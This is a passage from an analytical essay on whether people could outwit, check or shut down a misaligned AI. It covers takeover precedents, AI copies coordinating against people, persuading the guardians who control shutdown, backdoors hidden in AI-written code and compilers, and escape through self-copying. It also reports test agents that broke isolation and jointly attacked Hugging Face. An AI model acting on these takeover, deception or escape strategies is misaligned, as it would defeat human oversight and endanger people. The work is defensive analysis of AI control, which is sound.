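of work, or about 300 million copies working for a year. This is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces with their reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips. The figures are rough, and if each copy needed ten times as much computing there would be 30 million of them, but that would still be a very large army.

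The copies would be an army only if they acted together. Karnofsky assumes they would and leaves the reasons for another time. He thinks rivalry between AI companies wouldn't protect people if the AIs on every side coordinated against them. The AIs would behave well until they saw a chance of winning, like the AI in Bostrom's account. They would also need somewhere safe from shutdown, and might get it by recruiting people to rent servers for them or by making a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work.

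### Small armies that conquered empires

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for precedents in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Within three decades, three small European forces took control of places with far larger populations:

| | Own force | Disease | Local help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21** | About 500 soldiers at first | Smallpox from 1520 | Tens of thousands of troops | Took the Aztec capital |
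| **Francisco Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33** | 168 men at first | An epidemic may have killed the previous emperor | Enemies of the Incas, and both sides of a civil war | Captured the emperor, then the capital |
| **Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1507–15** | A few thousand men at most | No advantage | Some allies in the ports | Took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca |

Kokotajlo concludes that a fairly modest lead in technology, experience and cunning can be enough to win, so an AI might not have to be vastly superior. Pizarro's men, for example, knew how Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage. The Inca emperor Atahualpa had probably never heard of it, and when he came to meet them with thousands of lightly armed attendants, they seized him.

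In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall gives more weight to disease and to divisions among native peoples. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520. Smallpox then killed many of them, including their new emperor. Most of the army that besieged the city the next year came from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs.

Afonso is better evidence for Kokotajlo, since people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he took ports that his ships could supply and left the large inland states alone, and he failed at Aden in 1513. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese off Guangdong in 1521 and 1522. Chinese foundries also copied Portuguese cannon, so Portugal's small lead in technology over China did not last long.

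Kokotajlo also picked three successes. Of about 300 men who marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, only four survived.

The replies about disease and allies weaken the claim that Europeans won through superior knowledge, but they are less reassuring about AI, which might also use disease and human allies. Karnofsky lists biological weapons as something AIs might develop, and he expects AIs to recruit people through threats, deception or sincere promises of good treatment. The Tlaxcalans had their own quarrel with the Aztecs, so they did not have to be deceived into fighting them. An AI could likewise find governments and companies that would side with it because of their own quarrels.

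### Wars that the weaker side won

A larger sample of wars is more encouraging. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined about 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, judged by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 29 per cent of them. Its share of victories rose from 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 per cent after 1950.

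Arreguín-Toft explains the results by strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with conventional armies, the weaker side won about 24 per cent of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, with guerrillas facing a conventional invasion, for example, it won 63 per cent of the time. People facing an AI would be doing the equivalent if they avoided a contest of planning and research and instead fought over things they could still reach, such as power lines and chip supplies.

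However, his measure of power leaves out knowledge. Vietnamese fighters were weaker than the United States by his measure, but they understood their own country much better, and they had Soviet and Chinese weapons. So some of the upsets he counts may be victories for the side that knew more.

The stronger side in these wars could also usually go home. The United States left Vietnam because Americans decided the war wasn't worth continuing, and their country's survival was never at stake. An AI that expected people to delete it could not withdraw like this, and it would have no voters tired of the war. Guerrillas also rely on hiding among civilians whom the enemy is reluctant to kill, and a misaligned AI might not be reluctant.

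### How much is skill worth in chess and Go?

Chess players can measure an advantage in skill by having the stronger side start with fewer pieces. In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. They drew three and Komodo won the fourth. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. But since 2024 a version of the program Leela, trained to play without one of its knights, has beaten grandmasters in fast games. Its developers tuned it to play against weaker opponents, so it keeps the position complicated instead of playing as if the other side would make no mistakes.

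Extra material can therefore make up for a large gap in skill, but people need more of it as the stronger player learns what mistakes they make. Grandmasters also do better against these programs in slower games, which give them more time to think.

Go programs had a weakness that people could exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Its best trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not treat the ring as in danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games without help from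 a computer.

KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of the others was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network. The repairs stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won more than three-quarters of their games against each of the three programs.

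So an AI can be far better than people overall and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. But finding KataGo's weakness took a computer search that played a huge number of practice games against an unchanging copy. A company could run such a search on a model it hosts, but people fighting an AI that had escaped with improvements it had made to itself would have no copy to practise on. A failed attack might also teach the AI what to repair.

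Neither game closely resembles an open-ended conflict. In a review in Understanding AI, Lee points out that chess players see the whole board, know all the rules and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can settle the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have, and it would have to guess much of what they were doing. Lee adds that the physicists who made the atomic bomb possible did not end up running the United States, because their ideas were useless without the government's resources.

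His example is weaker than it looks because the physicists never tried to seize power. An advantage in starting forces also protects people only while it lasts. Karnofsky expects people to put AIs in charge of companies, robots and weapons because doing so is profitable. By the time a conflict began, the AIs would then have the forces they now lack. A chess program also can't add a new kind of piece to the board, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do the equivalent by inventing new technology.

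### Experiments and construction take time

New weapons have to work in the real world, and finding out whether they do takes time. Suppose a technology needs 20 rounds of design and testing, and each round takes people three months of thinking and one month of building and testing. People would therefore need 80 months. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would cut each three-month stretch of thinking to about two hours, but building and testing would still take 20 months in total, so it would finish only about four times as fast.

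Better designs could also reduce the number of rounds. If the AI needed only five, it would finish in five months. Much of Lee's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, whom he is reviewing, is about how few rounds it could need. They argue that people can't predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Lee replies that an AI trying to design living things would face the same difficulty. He thinks it would have to run experiments, as people do, and that many would fail.

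*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* makes a related point about nanomachines. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already studied each chip on it in isolation. Nobody has well-understood parts for nanomachines, so the designer of the first ones would have to test the parts as well.

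An AI could shorten the wait by running many experiments in parallel or by simulating some of them. It could also run them in secret, perhaps through laboratories that mistook it for an ordinary customer. The delay helps people only if they know that something is going on and don't spend the extra months arguing about whether it is dangerous.

### What cleverness can't unlock

Some problems stay hard for any opponent, however clever. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), a summary of their report for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest building defences on the limits of computing, information theory and physics. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They expect such defences to make attacks slower, require more resources and be easier to detect, but not to make them impossible.

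In their example, Alice sends a message to Bob while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find keys stored on a network, Alice and Bob keep them offline. If AIvan can pick up stray signals from their equipment, they put it inside a Faraday shield, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. If AIvan gets better at codebreaking, they use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If AIvan might discover entirely new methods, they use a one-time pad.

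Ordinary encryption works because there are too many possible keys to try. With a 256-bit key there are about 10⁷⁷, and a machine that tried 10³⁰ of them every second would take more than 10³⁹ years to get through them all. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a superintelligence might find one. A one-time pad leaves nothing to find. Alice combines each bit of her message with one bit of a random key that only she and Bob have:

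$$c = m \oplus k$$

Here m is the message, k is the key, c is what Alice sends, and ⊕ flips each message bit whose matching key bit is 1. Every key is equally likely, and for any message of the same length, some key would have produced the same c, so AIvan learns nothing about the content from c, no matter how well it thinks.

The proof assumes that the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused. In the Second World War, Soviet printers duplicated some pages of the country's one-time pads, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages. The key must also be as long as all the messages it protects, and someone has to deliver it by hand. That is practical for a few leaders sending orders, but not for a banking system.

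Critics of the RAND report object that people have already defeated several of the safeguards it recommends. The Stuxnet worm damaged uranium centrifuges in an Iranian plant cut off from the internet, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick. A Faraday shield can't stop a person from copying the key and walking out with it. The critics also doubt that governments could protect everything that matters, since an AI might turn nuclear weapons, reactors, water supplies or driverless cars against people, or invent a weapon that needs none of these. Testing and improving the defences could take years, which people might not have if AI advanced quickly. RAND agrees in *Planning and Preparedness* that tools for such a crisis have to exist long before it starts.

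These objections show that codes and shields are not enough, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim they are. More basically, encryption can keep an AI from reading orders, and similar methods can keep it from forging them, but neither can keep it from building a drone. Copies of a rogue AI could also encrypt their messages to one another, and people would be no more able to read those than AIvan could read Alice's.

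### How many guardians are enough?

An AI that can't break a lock may still persuade somebody to open it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They recommend dividing authority so that several people have to agree before anyone can act.

Suppose five people must all consent, and an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each one. If their decisions are independent, all five give in with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the AI finds one approach that sways everyone, such as a convincing false emergency. The probability that the AI succeeds becomes

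$$q + (1-q)\,p^{\,n} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^{5} \approx 10.2\%$$

where q is the chance of an approach that works on everybody, p is the chance of persuading one guardian, and n is the number of guardians. With ten guardians it would still be about 10 per cent. Once there are a few of them, it helps far more to make them less alike in what they believe and whom they trust. If all five get their news through the same network, or ask the same AI for advice, they are closer to being one guardian.

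A rule that everyone must agree is also awkward, since one guardian who is ill or out of reach can block a legitimate order. Secret-sharing schemes avoid this by splitting a key so that, for example, any three of five people can use it. But an AI then has to persuade only three of the five, and it succeeds 16 per cent of the time even if no single approach works on everyone.

The number of places to guard also matters. If a country had 1,000 sites, each with its own five independent guardians who must all agree, the AI would probably get into two or three. That may be tolerable for pumping stations, but not for stores of nuclear weapons.

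However, a guardian who refuses can report the approach. If half of those who refuse report it, an AI that approaches all five has about an 88 per cent chance of being reported. An AI that wants to stay hidden may therefore not risk approaching them, unless it can make the approach look like an ordinary request.

### Can AI talk people round?

The 30 per cent figure is invented, and there is little direct evidence about guardians. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played an AI in five role-playing games. In each, he tried to talk another player into letting him out of a box, using only text. He won three of the games and kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell why the losers gave in.

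Experiments on ordinary persuasion are much larger. In 2024, models were roughly level with good debaters. *This House Debates AI* reports that independent raters judged Llama 3.1 405B the winner of 51 per cent of 100 debates against 20 experienced human opponents. Newer models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to raise the rating, and then rated it again.

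AI raised ratings by about 8 points more than ordinary recruits did, and about 5 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4 points. In another experiment, AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, by getting people to donate more of a £1 bonus.

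Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to short replies at human speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing false claims.

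This suggests that guardians could easily gain some protection by accepting only short messages from an AI, with a delay between them, and having somebody else check each claim before they answer. The AI might still persuade them, since even the slowed AI in the study was as persuasive as the best-prepared people.

AI led on all ten topics and in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers compared. If a flood of plausible facts works on nearly everyone, choosing guardians of different ages or politics may do little to make them independent.

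These experiments are very different from persuading a guardian to hand over a key. The participants were online volunteers who risked at most a pound and broke no rule by changing their minds. A trained guardian would expect to be lied to and could lose their career by giving in. AI's effect also faded, from 13 points just after the conversation to 2 points five to ten months later. But the AI would need the guardian to give in only once, so an effect that lasts an afternoon could be enough.

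### Where people would stand

A company that hosts a model has the best chance of making up for knowing less than the model does. Even without understanding what the model is doing, the company can search a copy of it for weaknesses, slow down the messages it sends and cut its power. The AI's best chance is to persuade the few people who can order a shutdown not to do so, and they may already be talking to it every day.

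Copies of an AI scattered over many networks would be harder to outwit. If they coordinated, people would face the large numbers of AIs that Karnofsky warns about, although each copy would still need chips and power that somebody else controls. Storing keys offline and dividing authority among several people could keep weapons and money out of the copies' reach while people searched for the copies.

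An AI embedded in the economy would have less need to break codes or persuade anyone, because its users would have given it the passwords. For example, an AI that schedules a power grid sends commands that the equipment is designed to carry out. Encryption protects those commands from outsiders but doesn't stop the AI from sending harmful ones, so people would have to require human approval for the most dangerous commands while they still had staff able to judge them.

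A superior AI with its own industry would already have finished many of its experiments and built its factories, so the time those steps take would no longer protect people either. People could still keep their messages secret with a one-time pad, but the AI could attack the senders without reading the messages.

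## Could people check technology that an AI had designed?

Two people can encrypt messages with a one-time pad using pencil and paper, and can check for themselves that the method has no backdoor. Most of the other equipment people would need in a conflict with an AI depends on chips and software that are harder to check, and AI already writes a large share of the software.

People can use a machine without being able to repair, understand or verify it. Waterworks staff can use a pump controller if they know its settings, and they can repair it if they can swap a burnt-out circuit board for a spare. They understand it if they can explain how it works and predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tried. To verify it, they need good evidence that it does its job and does nothing else that could hurt them.

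People often have one of these abilities without the others. Workers at Y-12 made Fogbank for years without understanding the role an impurity played in it. If an AI hid a flaw in the pump controller's design, staff could repair the controller perfectly and still not be safe, because every spare board would have the same flaw.

Suppose the waterworks also keeps emergency controllers, and its staff practise with them twice a year. If the AI that runs the main pumps also designed these controllers, it could have made them all shut down when it sends a signal. The drills wouldn't reveal this, because the AI would have no reason to send the signal during a drill. The controllers would be of little use in a conflict unless someone other than the AI could inspect them.

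### How much AI-written code do people read?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed. His figure is probably far too low now, because it predates the AI systems that can work on code for hours by themselves. Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI coding tools.

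Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, shows how fast AI can replace code that people wrote. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes having Claude translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so this too is a company's account of its own product. He alone supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and in 11 days they produced a working translation that added slightly more than a million lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

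At 200 lines an hour, one careful reader would need about 5,000 hours to read the new code, or nearly three years of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of it himself but also relied on other checks. At least two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that the change was wrong. The new version also passed all of the more than a million checks in Bun's test suite, which existed before the translation. Sumner counts 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old ones that the new version fixes.

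These checks are good at finding honest mistakes. But in a conflict with Claude, copies of Claude could not serve as independent reviewers. Tests would also miss a flaw that appears only after a secret input. If that input is a random 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and finding the right one at a billion tries per second would take up to 585 years.

Nothing suggests that Bun contains such a flaw. But Claude Code, the tool through which Sumner directed the copies of Claude, has run on the new Bun since June 2026, so Claude wrote part of the tool that people use to give it orders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch to the new Bun by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code.

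Programmers elsewhere are also reading a smaller share of the code that goes into their products. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the developers submitted 196,212 pull requests, batches of changes that colleagues can review before accepting. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of these as AI-authored.

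| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
| **An automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to about 32%.

The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only if they notice something wrong, so this measure would miss a flaw that an AI had hidden well. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and other companies may be changing more slowly. In open-source projects for AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review, although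 only 17 per cent of changes there showed traces of AI by the end of the study.

### Why reading the source code isn't enough

People could read every line of a program's source code and still miss a deliberately hidden flaw. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that a computer runs. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a tampered-with compiler could recognise the source code of a login program and add a secret password to the machine code. Nobody would find the password by reading the login program's source code.

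Reading the compiler's source code might not reveal the trick. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one. The compromised compiler could also recognise its own source code and add the trick to every new version of itself. Whoever planted the trick could then delete it from the source code, and it would survive in the machine code each time somebody rebuilt the compiler. An AI that maintained the world's main compilers could in principle use this method to tamper with almost all new software.

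### Comparing builds from independent compilers

The computer scientist David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a way to detect Thompson's trick with a second compiler. Let B be the machine code of the suspect compiler, S its source code, and T a compiler that somebody else wrote. Write T(S) for the program that T produces from S. The inspector uses T to build the suspect compiler from its source code, and then uses the result to build it again:

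$$X = T(S), \qquad Y = X(S)$$

X and B will contain different machine code, because two compilers seldom translate a program in the same way. But both come from S, so if nothing has been tampered with, they do the same job and should produce identical output when they compile S. Y should therefore match B(S) bit for bit. If B contains Thompson's trick, B(S) will contain it too but Y won't, so the two will differ.

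T can have faults, or even traps of its own, as long as, when compiling S, it doesn't insert the same trap as the compiler being checked. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including GCC, which programmers use to build much free software, and a small compiler with a deliberate trap.

A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so people still have to read the source code. The method also needs a compiler that the AI hasn't altered. If the AI had rewritten every compiler in use, people would need an old one from an archive, and preferably an old computer to run it on.

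### Building everything from a program that people can read

People can avoid relying on any existing compiler by starting with a program so small that a person can check all of it. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for distributing free software, built their collection of more than 22,000 packages from a starting program of 357 bytes. The process works roughly like this:

1. The 357-byte program reads pairs of typed characters, such as 7F, and writes each pair as one byte of machine code. A person can check every byte of it against the processor's manual.
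2. People use it to build slightly better versions, which let them refer to places in a program by name instead of counting bytes.
3. With these they build an assembler, which lets them write each machine instruction as a short word.
4. The assembler builds a simple compiler, which builds a better one, and so on up to an old version of GCC, then newer versions, and then everything else.

People can read the source code at every stage, and each tool is built with tools whose source code they have already read. But the later stages contain millions of lines. The Guix developers also relied on an existing operating system, an existing program to manage the steps, and ordinary chips. Thompson warned in 1984 that a trap in the hardware would be even harder to find than one in a compiler.

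### Proofs that nobody has to follow

A design may also be too complicated for anybody to understand. People can sometimes verify it anyway, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anybody can multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer without knowing how it was found.

People can use formal proof to check an AI's long arguments without trusting the AI or following its reasoning. The AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. People do have to trust the kernel, but it has only a few thousand lines of code, and they can guard against errors in it by running several checkers written by different programmers. They should also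 check what the proof assumes, since an AI could prove anything by adding a false assumption that people don't notice.

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, and many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that about 42 per cent of the main results had a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 without one.

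| | What a computer has checked | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| **With a Lean proof (about 42%)** | Every step of the Lean proof | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the result is new |
| **Without one (about 58%)** | Nothing comparable | Every step as well |

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in one of them, which also invalidated a construction that the other two used (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). It revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were significant, but only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors,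 possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

Without a Lean proof, people have to work through the argument themselves, and OpenAI's manuscripts don't make this easy. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

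### What a specification leaves out

A formal proof establishes only the statement written in the formal language, which may not be the one people care about. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and released a paper and a proof in the formal language Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. The Lean code often places stronger conditions on certain functions than the paper does, so it can't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

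For technology, the statement to prove is that a product meets its specification, a precise description of what the product must and must never do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took about 11 person-years. At that rate, a proof for the new version of Bun would take about 1,300 person-years.

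AI could greatly reduce the work of producing such proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. But people would still have to read the specification and think of everything it should forbid. The specification of seL4 was nearly 5,000 lines long, more than half the length of the program.

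Specifications of physical things always leave something out. A proof about software assumes that memory chips keep whatever the software stores in them. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could corrupt data by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of the memory, and 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested had this fault. Even a perfect proof of a chip's design wouldn't show that the factory had followed it.

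Nobody can write a complete specification for a drug, because nobody has a complete description of the human body. Doctors test drugs on patients instead, and rare harms can escape them. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is still a 5 per cent chance that a trial with 3,000 patients will find no case at all:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A one-year trial also can't reveal harm that appears after five years, and an AI that wanted to hurt people could choose a drug that causes such delayed harm. Factory specifications have similar gaps. For example, a proof based on NNSA's records of Fogbank would have missed the impurity.

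### Checking everything or keeping a reserve

Instead of checking everything, people could keep a small set of older tools that they understand completely. Suppose these tools contain a million lines of code and two people read each line independently, at 200 lines an hour. This takes 10,000 hours, or about six people working for a year, and they only have to repeat it for code that changes. If a country's AI systems write a billion lines of new code a year, checking it the same way would take nearly 6,000 people every year, and more as the amount of code grew. These figures are only illustrative, and proofs and AI reviewers could reduce the number of people needed to check the new code, provided that people trusted the AI reviewers.

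Old hardware is easier to inspect than modern hardware. The 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran many early home computers, has about 3,500 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and traced its circuits closely enough to simulate it. A person looking at one transistor a second could see all of them in an hour, but would need more than 2,500 years for a modern AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

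A processor like the 6502 could control a pump or a valve, but it couldn't coordinate the two million batteries and car chargers in the grid example, so people relying on the reserve would have to run things much more simply. The reserve would also need spare parts, a factory that could make more, and staff who used it often enough to keep their skills. Even old software written by people contains mistakes that an AI could find and exploit. Keeping the reserve small and off the internet would limit that danger. People would also have to store copies of the software before an AI had any chance to alter them.

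If people withdrew a hosted model, the code it had already written would remain. They could find that code using labels like those at the company that He and colleagues studied, if they had kept the AI from changing the labels. Against scattered copies of a rogue AI, people would need some computers that they were sure the copies hadn't tampered with. Comparing builds could then help them restore the other computers.

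If an AI had been embedded in the economy for decades, almost everything would contain its work, and people couldn't replace or inspect all of it during a crisis. They would have to choose the few most important controls and move them to the reserve before a crisis began. A superior AI with its own industry could still destroy the reserve, however well people understood it.

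## Could an AI be shut down after it had spread?

People who keep a reserve of trusted equipment still have to stop the AI itself. This is easiest when the model runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can refuse new requests, cut off users, revoke the AI's passwords and, if none of this works, turn off the machines. Companies already run their models in several data centres, so a shutdown has to cover all of them, but one organisation controls the machines and knows where they are.

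The same switch works on AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks and may act on other people's computers. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the agents can't decide what to do next once it is turned off, but software they have already installed elsewhere may keep running.

### Nine days to identify the culprit

Even in this easy case, somebody has to know which model to stop. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 20 July OpenAI found that agents from one of its own tests had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

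*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI later stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

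OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, including four after the victim had gone public. It was running the test, so it could presumably have stopped the agents at any time if it had known what they were doing. Investigators tracing an attack to somebody else's model would probably have less evidence.

### What changes once copies run elsewhere

A trained model is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. After that, the developer can shut down only the copies it controls.

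A misaligned AI might have a reason to escape. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes one that would like to design a more capable successor but can't be sure the successor would share its goals. People have the same problem with AI, and if the AI can't solve it either, escaping may look safer than building a successor.

Copies can also spread faster than people remove them. Suppose that each copy makes g new ones a day, and that people then find and delete a share r of the total. The number of copies, N, changes from one day to the next according to

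$$N_{t+1} = N_t\,(1+g)(1-r)$$

If each copy makes g new copies a day, and people then delete a fraction r of all the copies, the copies die out only if r is greater than g/(1 + g). If every copy makes one new copy a day, people have to delete more than half of them every day. If a single AI spread at this rate for nine days before anybody noticed, there would be 512 copies. It couldn't keep doubling for long, because each copy of a large model needs expensive chips, and the owners of those chips would eventually notice that something was using them.

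The last few copies are the hardest to remove. If there are 1,000 copies and people have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of finding them all. A stored copy that isn't running uses no computing power and sends no messages, so searchers have little to detect, and somebody could start it months later. If the developer has published the model, thousands of people may hold copies legally, and a government that wanted to remove them all would have to persuade or force those people to delete them.

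People may not need to find every copy of the AI. A few copies on stolen chips would probably be much less dangerous than thousands in large data centres. People could tolerate those few as long as they kept searching for copies and kept the number low.

### Could one country stop every copy by itself?

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote RAND's proposals for defences based on the limits of computing, has examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice. His 2025 paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. He assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe, so even very destructive measures are worth considering.

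Vermeer's paper covers only some ways of stopping a scattered AI. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres or isolating part of a network, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He also excludes microwave weapons and physical strikes on power or computing sites, which he thinks would be hard to extend to the whole world. He says that if people could identify particular targets, they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres, or to a whole region, than to set off nuclear weapons.

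### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear explosion in space can send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground. The pulse produces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

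He doubts the pulse would destroy enough of the right equipment. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's strength tenfold, and the large data centres that people would most want to hit may be among the better shielded buildings. The damage would depend on so many details that nobody could know it without setting off a real pulse.

The power grid is more exposed, because long wires pick up more of the pulse. An AI might therefore lose its electricity even if its chips survived. But people would lose theirs too, along with the communications and computers they needed to fight what remained of the AI. If the AI had shielded robots, or backups it could restore itself from, the attack could leave people less able to resist it than before.

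The United States would also be using nuclear weapons to cripple countries that had done nothing to it. Unless it first convinced their governments of its purpose, the launch would look like the start of a nuclear war, and nuclear-armed states might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially if the attack had to work worldwide.

### Shutting down the internet

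An internet shutdown would aim to keep copies from reaching new machines and from coordinating with one another. But the internet has no central switch, and Vermeer finds that routing, naming and physical links each resist a shutdown for different reasons:

| | How it works | Why a shutdown would be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Routing** | Independent networks tell one another which addresses they can reach | Many of the largest networks are outside the United States, and an AI might find routes through smaller ones |
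| **Naming** | A system of servers translates website names into numerical addresses | Other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
| **Physical links** | Exchange points and undersea cables join the networks together | There are too many of them, and satellites and private lines would remain |

Vermeer considers the naming system the easiest of the three to shut down. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and three in allied countries. Even if all of them cooperated, many websites would stay reachable for about a day, until copies of the records expired. After that, the shutdown might harm people more than the AI, because names exist to save people from having to remember long numbers.

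Physically disconnecting the internet would be the most thorough method but the least practical. By one count there are more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Thousands of workers at hundreds of sites would have to pull out cables, and nearly every government would have to agree.

None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and they would have to organise that work without the internet while many services that rely on it were failing.

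### Hunting the AI with other AI

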